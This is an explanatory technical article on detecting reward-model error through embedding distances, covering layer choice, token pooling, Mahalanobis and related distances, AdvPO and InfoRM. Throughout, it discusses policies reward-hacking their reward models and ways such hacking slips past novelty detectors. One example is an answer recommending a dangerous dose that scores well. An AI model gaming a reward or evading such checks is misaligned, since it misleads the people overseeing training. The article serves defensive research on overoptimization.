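# Choosing the layer and the token pooling for embedding distances in reward models

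## How a reward model's hidden states become a distance score

A reward model is a language model with a small output head that gives a response a single score. It learns to score responses from human or AI preferences. Developers use the scores as the reward when they train chat models by reinforcement learning, and also to pick the best of several candidate responses. The score replaces a human judgement that would take too long to make, and it is sometimes wrong. The reward error is the gap between the score and the quality it should measure.

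A reward model's score doesn't show when its error is large. One warning sign is novelty, because the score is less trustworthy when a response is unlike anything in the model's training data. Engineers measure novelty by taking a vector the model already computes when scoring the response and calculating its distance from the vectors of familiar responses, called the reference set. This takes little computation and needs no second model. However, a reward model computes thousands of vectors for every response, and the distance depends on which ones are used.

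### The grid of hidden states

A reward model is usually a converted decoder-only transformer, the architecture behind most chat models. It splits the prompt and response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers. It then passes these vectors through $L$ blocks, or layers. Each layer outputs one vector per token, the hidden state $h(\ell, t)$ for layer $\ell$ and token $t$, so the hidden states form a grid of layers by tokens. A model with about eight billion parameters often has 32 layers and $d = 4096$, in which case a 300-token response fills 9,600 cells of the grid.

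Attention moves information between tokens. Inside each block, a token's vector receives a weighted sum of information from other tokens' vectors, and the block computes the weights from the vectors themselves. In a decoder-only model the attention is causal, so $h(\ell, t)$ depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. The hidden state at the first token of a response therefore reflects the prompt and almost none of the response, and only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole response.

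Residual connections govern the other side of the grid. A block does not replace the vector that enters it but adds an update to it:

$$h(\ell, t) = h(\ell-1, t) + \Delta(\ell, t),$$

where the block computes $\Delta(\ell, t)$ from the previous layer's hidden states at tokens 1 to $t$. Hidden states in neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other for this reason, and a feature that an early block adds can survive to the top of the stack. It can also fade in relative terms, as later blocks add larger updates on top of it.

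### From preferences to a score

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt $x$, one that a judge chose, $y_c$, and one that the judge rejected, $y_r$. The standard recipe, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

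$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}.$$

Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$ over the pairs. If the chosen response already scores one point higher than the rejected one, the formula gives the judge's choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes harder to reverse the order. Adding ten points to every score would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair. A reward of 3.2 therefore has no absolute meaning, and it comes with no estimate of its uncertainty.

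The score comes from a linear head on top of the transformer. By default the head takes the hidden state of the final layer $L$ at the last real token $T$, often an end-of-sequence token that marks where the text stops (in a padded batch, the software first has to find it), and computes

$$r(x, y) = w^\top h(L, T),$$

sometimes with a constant added. Other designs score every token or every step of a chain of reasoning, but Lambert treats the single score from one linear head as the most common.

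A linear head reduces a $d$-dimensional hidden state to one number. Two responses with very different hidden states get the same score if their components along the head's weight vector $w$ match. A distance between hidden states also uses the other components, so it can carry information that the score lacks.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

The score can be treated as true quality plus an error. If we sample $N$ responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, that response tends to have high quality, a large upward error, or some of each. As $N$ grows, the selected response comes from further into the tail of the score distribution, where the reward model was trained on few comparable responses and its errors can be large.

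Yu, Wu and Block measured this in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. For each problem, they sampled up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose with the number of samples, $N$, to a peak of 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at $N = 512$. Reinforcement learning has the same problem over many training updates. The reward rises while the true quality falls, which is called overoptimization.

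A common remedy is to subtract a penalty before choosing or training:

$$r_{\text{pen}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda\, u(x, y),$$

where $u$ is some non-negative measure of uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The hope is that $u$ stays small on ordinary good responses and grows on the strange ones that owe their high scores to error. For $u$, Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce one of the reward model's hidden states on typical responses, and used its prediction error on new ones. Accuracy at $N = 512$ went up to 81.1%. When they replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, the best result at $N = 512$ was only 74.9%, so the reward model's own hidden states contributed something that arbitrary features did not.

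It is less clear how much the reward still contributed. Selecting on low uncertainty alone reached 80.3% on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks far from the maths problems used to train the small network, accuracy fell to 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the penalised reward, but was 22.1% with low uncertainty alone. Much of the benefit in these experiments seems to come from staying close to the typical answer, whatever its reward. That works when the typical answer is fairly good, but would work poorly when the best response is unusual.

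Another candidate for $u$ is the disagreement among several reward models, but this requires keeping all of them in memory. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach and instead proposes a confidence width computed from the final-layer vector of a single model, which is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance below. With $d = 4096$, a distance of this kind takes about 17 million multiplications per response, while running one token through an eight-billion-parameter model takes several billion.

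### Four ways to measure the distance

Let $z$ be the single vector representing a response, and let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the vectors of the reference set. Their mean $\mu$ is called the centroid, and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.

Researchers usually grade a distance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random unfamiliar example gets a larger distance than a random familiar one, and *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) counts ties as one half. With 100 responses of each kind and no ties, an AUROC of 0.83 means that the distance correctly orders 8,300 of the 10,000 mixed pairs. Random ordering would give about 0.5. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but *A Baseline for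 Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warns that it is not ideal when one kind of example is far rarer than the other.

**Cosine distance to the centroid** compares directions and ignores lengths:

$$D_{\cos}(z) = 1 - \frac{z^\top \mu}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert \mu \rVert}.$$

The cosine distance is 0 when $z$ points the same way as the centroid and 1 when the two are at right angles. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses a cosine distance between hidden states to gauge how unfamiliar a trained model's responses have become to a reward model. The measure's weakness is anisotropy, which means that a model's hidden states tend to share a common direction, so even unrelated texts have similar vectors. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that in GPT-2, a small model by present standards, the average cosine similarity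 between random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer. When similarities are that close to 1, all cosine distances are near zero and the differences that matter are very small.

**Mahalanobis distance** subtracts the mean and then scales each direction by how much the reference set varies along it:

$$D_M(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu).$$

Strictly, $D_M$ is the squared distance. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, omit the square root, which does not affect the ranking. They also point out that if the reference vectors followed a Gaussian distribution, $D_M$ would be the negative log-probability of $z$, up to a constant and a factor of two. Inverting $\Sigma$ requires some variation in every direction, so the reference set needs more responses than the vector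 has dimensions. Otherwise, engineers add a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$.

A two-dimensional example shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose the reference vectors have mean $(10, 0)$, standard deviations of 4 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, and no correlation between the axes. Response A has the vector $(16, 0)$ and response B has $(10, 2)$.

| Distance from the reference set | Response A | Response B |
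|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 6 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis, squared | $6^2/16 = 2.25$ | $2^2/0.25 = 16$ |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.019 |

A is three times as far from the centroid as B by Euclidean distance. But the reference responses vary widely along the first axis, so A is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, while B is four standard deviations out along an axis where they hardly vary. A detector that uses Mahalanobis distance therefore flags B. Cosine distance also puts B further out, but partly by luck, because A happens to lie on the same ray as the centroid. The point $(100, 0)$ lies on that ray too, so its cosine distance would also be zero, even though it is 22.5 standard deviations from the mean. B's cosine distance is tiny because B and the centroid share a large first component, which is a small example of anisotropy.

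**Relative Mahalanobis distance** subtracts a second distance, from a broad background set with its own mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$D_R(z) = D_M(z; \mu, \Sigma) - D_M(z; \mu_0, \Sigma_0).$$

Subtracting the background distance helps because the plain distance adds up hundreds or thousands of directions, most of which may have nothing to do with novelty. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined each direction separately in an image classifier. Familiar and unfamiliar images differed clearly along the 120 directions of greatest variance and hardly at all along the others, yet the others made up much of the total distance and made the two groups harder to separate. Subtracting the background distance removed most of their contribution and raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. In the two-dimensional example,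 suppose the background has the same mean as the reference set and a variance of 16 along the first axis and 4 along the second. The background distances are then 2.25 for A and 1 for B, and the relative distances are 0 and 15. The first axis no longer contributes because the reference set and the background have the same variance along it.

On text, relative Mahalanobis distance can do much better than the plain version, but it can also do worse. Ren and colleagues (2022) tested it on a model that summarised BBC articles, using general web text as the background. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the AUROC computed from the input rose from 0.651 to 0.828. In their translation experiments, the same correction lowered the AUROC on legal text from 0.511 to 0.389, which is worse than chance. In their 2021 work, on a BERT model fine-tuned to sort user requests, plain Mahalanobis distance already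 reached 0.979, and the relative version reached 0.976. A reward model is also fine-tuned, so the size of the gain there should be tested.

**Nearest-neighbour distance** does without the centroid altogether. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every vector to unit length and take the distance to the $k$-th closest member of the reference set:

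$$D_k(z) = \left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert} - \frac{z_{(k)}}{\lVert z_{(k)} \rVert} \right\rVert,$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is that $k$-th neighbour. This helps when familiar responses fall into clusters, say code, refusals and short factual answers. The mean of such a set may lie in empty space between the clusters, and a response that landed exactly there would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero although it resembles nothing in the set. The price is storing every reference vector instead of one mean and one matrix. With an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, Sun and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.946 against 0.865 for Mahalanobis distance, but Mahalanobis won on two of the five sets of unfamiliar images. Image classifiers are also some way from reward models. Scaling to unit length makes the measure a form of cosine distance, too, so anisotropy affects it as well.

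All four measure novelty, which is only one source of reward error. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which presents a library of uncertainty measures, notes that distances of this family capture uncertainty from missing data but cannot identify ambiguous inputs among familiar ones. Similarly, a reward model that has learned to overrate long, confident answers will overrate familiar ones too, and their distance from the reference set will be small even though their reward is too high.

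The formulas also don't specify how to compute $z$, and published methods differ. Ren and colleagues (2022) average the final-layer hidden states over the output tokens. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) suggest the same average for text that a decoder generates. The reward head, however, uses the final layer at a single token. Anyone who builds such a detector has to choose a layer, a rule for pooling the hidden states of many tokens into one vector, and whether to include the prompt and the end-of-sequence token along with the response.

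## The case for the final layer and the last token

The simplest choice is the vector that the reward head takes as input, which is the final-layer hidden state at the last token, $e(x, y) = h(L, T)$. This choice is convenient, and under certain assumptions a distance computed from $e$ also gives an upper bound on the reward error. The derivation of this bound does not work for other layers or pooling rules.

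The argument has four premises:

1. The score is a linear function of $e$. This is true by construction.
2. True quality is also a linear function of $e$, for some ideal weights $w^*$ that nobody knows.
3. The map from text to $e$ is fixed, so training only has to estimate the weights.
4. The training data determine the weights well in some directions and poorly in others.

If all four hold, the whole reward error comes from the gap between the estimated weights $\hat w$ and the ideal ones:

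$$\hat r(x, y) - r^*(x, y) = (\hat w - w^*)^\top e(x, y).$$

A response is risky when its $e$ points in a direction where the data left the weights uncertain. On this view, earlier layers and other tokens don't matter because they affect the score only through $e$.

### The width of a linear head's uncertainty

Linear regression gives the cleanest derivation. Suppose that every training response $i$ came with a direct quality label $q_i = w^{*\top} e_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ on large weights, estimates

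$$\hat w = M^{-1} \sum_i e_i q_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top.$$

Each outer product $e_i e_i^\top$ adds to $M$ along the direction of $e_i$, so $M$ is large in directions with plenty of data. Substituting the labels into the formula gives the error on a new response with vector $e$:

$$e^\top(\hat w - w^*) = e^\top M^{-1} \sum_i e_i \varepsilon_i \;-\; \lambda\, e^\top M^{-1} w^*.$$

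The first term is noise, with variance $s^2\, e^\top M^{-1} (M - \lambda I) M^{-1} e$, which is at most $s^2\, e^\top M^{-1} e$. The second is the bias from the ridge penalty. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its size is at most $\sqrt{\lambda}\, \lVert w^* \rVert \sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}$. Both terms scale with the same quantity,

$$u(e) = \sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e},$$

so with high probability the error is at most $b\,u(e)$, where $b$ depends on the noise, the ridge term, the size of $w^*$ and the confidence level. The product $b\,u(e)$ is the confidence width.

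Suppose the training set has 100 responses at $(1, 0)$ and four at $(0, 1)$, with $\lambda = 1$. Then $M$ is diagonal with entries 101 and 5. The value of $u$ is 0.10 for a new response at $(1, 0)$ and 0.45 for one at $(0, 1)$, where there is far less data. Doubling the length of $e$ doubles $u$.

This is almost the Mahalanobis distance. If the regression includes an intercept and the ridge term is negligible, then $u^2 = (1 + D_M)/n$, where $D_M$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the $n$ training responses, so both give the same ranking of responses. Without an intercept, the width is measured from the origin instead of the centroid, so it is zero at $e = 0$ even if no training response was near there.

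### What pairwise preferences change

Reward models learn from comparisons, and with a fixed $e$ the Bradley-Terry loss depends on a pair only through the difference $\delta_i = e(x_i, y_c) - e(x_i, y_r)$. Differentiating the loss twice with respect to the weights, and adding the ridge term, gives the matrix that replaces $M$:

$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\, \delta_i \delta_i^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the judge's choice. The factor $p_i(1 - p_i)$ is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and about 0.01 when the model gives the choice a probability of 99%, so easy comparisons say little about the weights. The larger change is that anything the two responses have in common cancels out of $\delta_i$.

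Zhang and colleagues, who adapted this kind of confidence width to reward models from work on neural bandits (algorithms that choose actions under uncertainty), use a different matrix. They add the outer products of the chosen and rejected vectors separately. For each pair, with $s_i = e(x_i, y_c) + e(x_i, y_r)$, that sum equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\delta_i \delta_i^\top + s_i s_i^\top\big).$$

The $s_i s_i^\top$ term treats shared content as evidence about the weights, and comparisons contain no such evidence.

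Suppose, for example, that in each of 100 pairs the chosen response is at $(1, 0.5)$ and the rejected one is at $(1, -0.5)$. The first coordinate could stand for a trait that every training response has, such as being written in English. Every difference is then $(0, 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$ and the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ left out for simplicity, the matrix of differences has diagonal entries 1 and 101, and $u$ for the vector $(1, 0)$ is 1, the same as with no data. With the separate sums, the diagonal entries are 201 and 51, and $u$ drops to 0.07.

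The wider value seems algebraically right to me, because the head fits the comparisons equally well whatever weight it puts on the first coordinate.

The mistake is harmless while every candidate response has the trait, because the unknown weight then shifts all their scores equally. It matters once optimisation produces a response that lacks the trait.

### Adversarial Policy Optimization

Zhang and colleagues built Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO) on this width. It takes $e$ from the final layer only. They describe $e$ as the last-layer embedding of the prompt and response and don't name a token, but a standard reward model applies its linear head to the last token's embedding. The matrix $M$ needs computing only once, after reward training. The theory does not give a usable value of $b$, so they tuned $b^2$ over 1, 5, 10 and 15.

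The obvious way to use the width is to subtract it from each response's reward. AdvPO instead looks for the worst head that is still plausible, judged over the policy's responses as a whole (the policy is the chat model in training). Let $g$ be the average $e$ of the policy's responses minus the average $e$ of some acceptable reference responses to the same prompts. Among all heads with $(w - \hat w)^\top M (w - \hat w) \le b^2$, the one least favourable to the policy is

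$$w = \hat w - \frac{b\, M^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}},$$

and under that head the policy's average advantage over the reference responses is

$$\hat w^\top g - b \sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

Training maximises this quantity, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. It is less pessimistic than penalising responses one at a time, because the width of an average is never more than the average of the widths. But deviations can cancel. If half the responses move away from the reference in one direction and half in the opposite direction, $g$ and the penalty are both zero.

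To test the width itself, Zhang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to stand in for human judgement. They used it to label preference pairs, flipped 30% of the labels, and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the result. They then optimised a policy against the smaller model for 1,500 steps, with no penalty for drift. They did this on Anthropic HH, which contains dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, which contains Reddit posts with summaries. On both, the width grew with the gap between the smaller model's reward and the gold reward. The disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, and on TL;DR it did not rise steadily with the gap.

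This correlation is encouraging, but both quantities tend to rise over a training run that is going wrong, so anything else that drifts steadily, such as response length, could show a similar correlation. Picking out the overrated response among several from the same stage of training is harder.

They also trained policies with reward models fitted to real human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted when its two judgments conflicted or it called a tie. The comparisons used 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. In the table, PPO is proximal policy optimization, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The remaining percentages are almost all ties.

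| Comparison | Anthropic HH, win–loss (%) | TL;DR, win–loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a per-response width penalty vs. plain PPO | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
| AdvPO vs. plain PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO vs. AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

Much of AdvPO's large TL;DR win over plain PPO comes from the reference responses. When PPO had them too, AdvPO's lead shrank from 57 points to 16. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 55–39 would still occur about one time in eight with 100 prompts. The width probably helps, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much.

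### InfoRM's compressed space

A second line of work keeps the final layer but adds a stage between it and the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes InfoRM, a reward model with an information bottleneck. A linear encoder turns the final hidden state into the mean and spread of a Gaussian with 128 or 256 dimensions. The model draws a latent vector from that Gaussian, and a small neural network turns it into a reward. The training loss adds to the Bradley-Terry loss a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the Gaussian departs from a standard one. This penalty discourages the model from keeping information about the input, so it should keep only what helps to predict preferences.

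Miao and colleagues used responses from the policy before reinforcement learning as a reference set, and measured the Mahalanobis distance of later responses from this set in the latent space. They tested this method with Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 15 datasets, including AlpacaFarm (general instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), WebGPT and PKU-SafeRLHF (safety prompts). GPT-4 labelled a response as reward-hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or wandered far from the question.

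Miao and colleagues report that, in every combination of model and dataset, hacked responses lay much further from the reference set than normal ones, which stayed close to it. They show this in plots but give no AUROC to compare with other detectors. GPT-4 labeled the responses after seeing the prompt and the response but not the reward, so "hacked" means visibly bad in one of three ways, whether or not the reward model overrated the response. Repetitive answers also tend to be long, so length may account for part of the separation.

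For Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones. Euclidean distances for the two groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distances were close to zero for nearly all responses.

To detect reward hacking from the distance, Miao and colleagues use the fact that squared Mahalanobis distances of Gaussian vectors follow a chi-squared distribution. In 128 dimensions, the average squared distance is 128, and only 1% of ordinary responses should exceed about 168. Before this test, they trim outlying reference responses and apply a mapping that preserves local structure, so the distances are not quite those of the raw latent vectors. The share of responses beyond the 1% cut-off stayed low early in training and rose sharply when hacking set in. Miao and colleagues also subtract the unsquared distance from the reward during training. With Llama2-7B,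 the policy trained with this penalty beat the one trained with InfoRM alone by 39.2% to 16.3% on harmlessness prompts, but only by 28.2% to 24.2% on helpfulness prompts.

The comparison with a standard reward model is the most important result for the argument about the final layer. In that model's feature space, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the conference paper that introduced the method, had also reported no such link in reward models without the bottleneck. If this is right, the vector that an ordinary reward head uses is a poor place to look for hacking, which fits poorly with the AdvPO results.

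The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the 2025 comparison relies on t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors on a plane. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but can badly distort larger distances. A Mahalanobis distance in the standard model's final layer might still have separated responses that looked mixed together on the plane.

Miao and colleagues also justify their penalty theoretically by showing that it is equivalent to optimising against the worst plausible head. Their proof starts with the matrix of differences $\delta_i$, as pairwise data require, but then replaces it with twice the covariance of ordinary responses, which assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent. Two answers to the same prompt usually share a topic, a language and other features, so this assumption removes from the proof the problem that pairwise data create. The proof also assumes a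 linear head, while InfoRM's decoder is a multilayer network.

### Head error and feature error

So far $e$ has counted as fixed and correct. Without that assumption, true quality has a second part:

$$r^*(x, y) = w^{*\top} e(x, y) + \eta(x, y),$$

where $\eta$ is whatever no choice of weights could recover from $e$. The reward error becomes

$$\hat r - r^* = \underbrace{(\hat w - w^*)^\top e}_{\text{head error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\eta(x, y)}_{\text{feature error}}.$$

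The confidence width limits the head error and leaves the feature error out.

The AdvPO proof includes a term for feature error. Zhang and colleagues assume an infinitely wide network, show that the term stays below a constant, and drop the constant when they compare responses. But feature error could still vary below that constant, from near zero on familiar responses to near the constant on unfamiliar ones. The dropped term would then be the most useful one for detecting novel responses.

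Defenders of the final-layer features argue that pretraining on huge amounts of text produces representations that generalise well, while the head learns from preference data alone. They cite experiments in which refitting only a network's last layer on a small clean dataset made it much less dependent on spurious cues. In another experiment, a language model fine-tuned on noisy labels still did well once researchers fitted a head to correct labels. These results are good evidence that final layers often contain more information than the original head uses. However, the researchers chose the test tasks in advance, so the results may not extend to the unforeseen responses that optimisation against a reward model can produce. Reward training also usually changes the whole network, so the embedding $e$ depends on the preference data too.

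Here is how a response can slip through. Suppose an intermediate layer represents three properties of a medical answer: how directly it addresses the question, how clearly it is written, and how far its claims depart from established medicine. Answer A is sound and has the values $(2, 1, 0)$. Answer B has the same structure and style but recommends a dangerous dose, and has the values $(2, 1, 5)$. Few answers in the preference data contained errors like this, so training gave the model little reason to keep the third property. By the final layer, only 1% of it survives, mixed into the second coordinate:

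$$e_A = (2,\ 1), \qquad e_B = (2,\ 1.05).$$

Suppose the head's weights are $(1, 0.5)$ and $M$, computed from 1,000 training responses with $\lambda = 1$, is diagonal with entries 4,001 and 1,001. True quality weights the first two properties as the head does, but also subtracts 1.5 times the third.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 2.500 | 2.525 |
| True quality | 2.5 | −5.0 |
| $u(e)$ | 0.0447 | 0.0458 |

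B gets a slightly higher reward than A and an interval of almost the same width. Raising $b$ would not help, because any value large enough to cover B's error would widen A's interval nearly as much. But at the intermediate layer, if familiar answers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the third property, B is ten standard deviations from the mean.

A signal can remain detectable after the final layer shrinks it. Suppose the final layer kept the third property in a separate coordinate, still at 1% of its size. B's value there would be 0.05, against a standard deviation of 0.005 among familiar answers. Inverting $M$ enlarges directions with little variation, so without a ridge term on that coordinate, $u$ for B would rise to 0.32, about seven times the value for A. With $\lambda = 1$ it would be only 0.067, because the ridge term far exceeds such a small variance. The final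 layer fails as a detector when unusual content lies in a direction where familiar responses already vary a lot, or when the regularisation is too strong for the scale of the signal.

InfoRM necessarily discards some information. A model such as Llama2-7B has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, and the encoder for a 128-dimensional latent space reduces them to 256, a mean and a spread for each dimension. A linear map of that kind sends at least 3,840 independent directions to zero, so two responses that differ only along those directions have the same latent distribution, however unusual one of them is. This compression may be why repetitive and evasive answers stand out so clearly, but it can also erase novelty unrelated to the preferences in the training data. Zhang and colleagues list intermediate layers as a possible source of more accurate estimates, and those layers do better than the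 last one in several studies of novelty detection.

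## Why intermediate layers often detect unfamiliar text better

For many models and many kinds of unfamiliar text, some layer before the last gives a higher AUROC than the last layer does. This claim is weaker than it sounds. Let $A(\ell, Q)$ be the AUROC of a distance computed at layer $\ell$ when the unfamiliar texts come from source $Q$. The claim is that

$$\max_{\ell < L} A(\ell, Q) > A(L, Q)$$

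for many sources $Q$. The best layer can be a different one for each source, so it doesn't follow that any fixed middle layer beats the last one overall. Some invented AUROCs for a 32-layer model illustrate this:

| | Unfamiliar topic | Garbled text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.825 |
| Layer 20 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.830 |
| Layer 32 (last) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.855 |

An earlier layer has the highest AUROC in each of the first two columns, but the last layer has the best average. Layer 32 is therefore the best choice for an engineer who doesn't know which kind of novelty to expect. An oracle, meaning someone who knew the best layer for each kind in advance, would average 0.945. This shows that the layers contain the signal, but nobody can count on reaching that average without knowing what the unfamiliar text will look like. The figure is also somewhat too high, because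 picking the highest score among many layers partly selects for luck.

People often support the claim by citing findings that intermediate layers make better embeddings for tasks such as search and classification, and that they are better at predicting which answers are wrong. Both abilities are related to novelty detection, but a layer can do well on either and still be bad at separating unfamiliar text from familiar text.

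### Better embeddings and better error prediction

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared text embeddings, single vectors used to classify, cluster or compare texts, taken from every layer of several language models. Some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every one of the 32 tasks. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3; BERT, an encoder that attends in both directions; LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 converted to do the same; and Mamba, which carries a running state along the text instead of using attention. The tasks came from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark and included sorting banking queries by intent, grouping research papers by field and finding duplicate questions from a help forum.

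*Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) reports average scores for three models. The best layer scored higher than the last layer in each, with 53.3% versus 49.8% in Pythia-410M, 50.9% versus 46.9% in Mamba-130M, and 66.8% versus 64.7% in an 8-billion-parameter LLM2Vec. LLM2Vec had the smallest gain and was the only one of the three trained to produce embeddings. We would expect this if a model's last layer is suited to the output it was trained to produce. But LLM2Vec is also about twenty times the size of the Pythia model, so the comparison is only suggestive.

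These results provide little evidence about how well a layer detects unfamiliar text. A search engine works better if a sentence and a misspelled copy of it have nearly the same vector, while a detector of garbled text needs the two vectors to differ. The embedding tasks also use only ordinary text, so a layer could do well on them and still give a bizarre response a vector close to those of familiar responses.

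Predicting wrong answers is closer to what a user of a reward model wants than detecting unfamiliar text. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) had the decoders LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B answer questions and translate sentences. They marked each output right or wrong by its word overlap with a reference answer, then trained a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) to predict the mark from hidden states and output probabilities. The middle layer generally gave slightly better predictions than the last. Liu and colleagues compared only these two layers, so the result is unlikely to come from picking the best of dozens of layers by chance.

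Their random forest, though, could learn which directions mattered from labelled examples of right and wrong answers, whereas a distance from a reference set uses no such labels. What the forest learned was also partly specific to its training dataset. For Gemma-7B on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages, the AUROC was 0.762 after training on CoQA and 0.730 after training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The best simple measure based on output probabilities, which needs no training, scored 0.725.

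### Text classifiers

The direct evidence on unfamiliar text is a few years old and comes from encoders. In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned six models from the BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa families to classify text in English, French, German and Spanish, for instance film reviews by sentiment or banking queries by intent. They treated a classifier's training dataset as familiar and other datasets in the same language as unfamiliar, which gave about 180 pairs.

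They computed three novelty scores at every layer. The first was the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class of training texts, and the second was the negative cosine similarity to the closest training text. The third, integrated rank-weighted depth, projects all the vectors onto many random directions. For each direction, it finds the share of training texts on either side of the new text and keeps the smaller share. The average of these shares is close to one half for a text at the center of the training texts and close to zero for one far outside them.

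| Score | Last layer | Best layer (oracle) | Mean of all layers' scores | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Cosine | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Rank-weighted depth | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Average of the three | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

About three quarters of the average gap between the last layer and the best one (0.84 against 0.94) comes from rank-weighted depth, which did badly at the last layer. With Mahalanobis distance, the measure most relevant to reward models, even an oracle choice of layer gained only 0.03. That gain is still useful, since it cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 8% to 5%. The results also varied a lot between pairs of datasets, with standard deviations around 0.1, so the average gain is a poor guide to any single case.

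The last column of the table shows a way to use all the layers without an oracle. Darrin and colleagues treat the scores from successive layers as a profile of the text, and look for unusual profiles:

1. Compute the chosen score at every layer, separately for each class the classifier knows. With 12 layers and 20 classes, this gives 20 profiles of 12 numbers each.
2. Compare each profile with the profiles of training texts from the same class, using a standard anomaly detector.
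3. Keep the lowest of the 20 anomaly values, because a familiar text only has to resemble one class.
4. Flag the text if that value is above a threshold.

An isolation forest suits the second step because it doesn't need examples of unfamiliar text. It picks one of the 12 numbers at random, splits the profiles at a random value, and repeats this until each profile is alone. An unusual profile ends up alone after few splits, so the average number of splits over many random trees measures how ordinary a profile is.

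A reward model has no classes, so each response has a single profile and the third step is unnecessary. The reference profiles should come from responses that were not used to compute the distances. Otherwise, with a nearest-neighbour score, each reference response would be its own nearest neighbour, with a distance of zero at every layer.

Combining layers can beat the oracle, because the oracle uses one layer for a whole dataset, while a profile can use several for each text. Darrin and colleagues raised the AUROC to 0.99 by applying rank-weighted depth to profiles of cosine scores. The same detector reached only 0.81 on Mahalanobis profiles, well below the last layer alone. Of the eight methods they tried for combining Mahalanobis distances across layers, only the isolation forest did better than the last layer.

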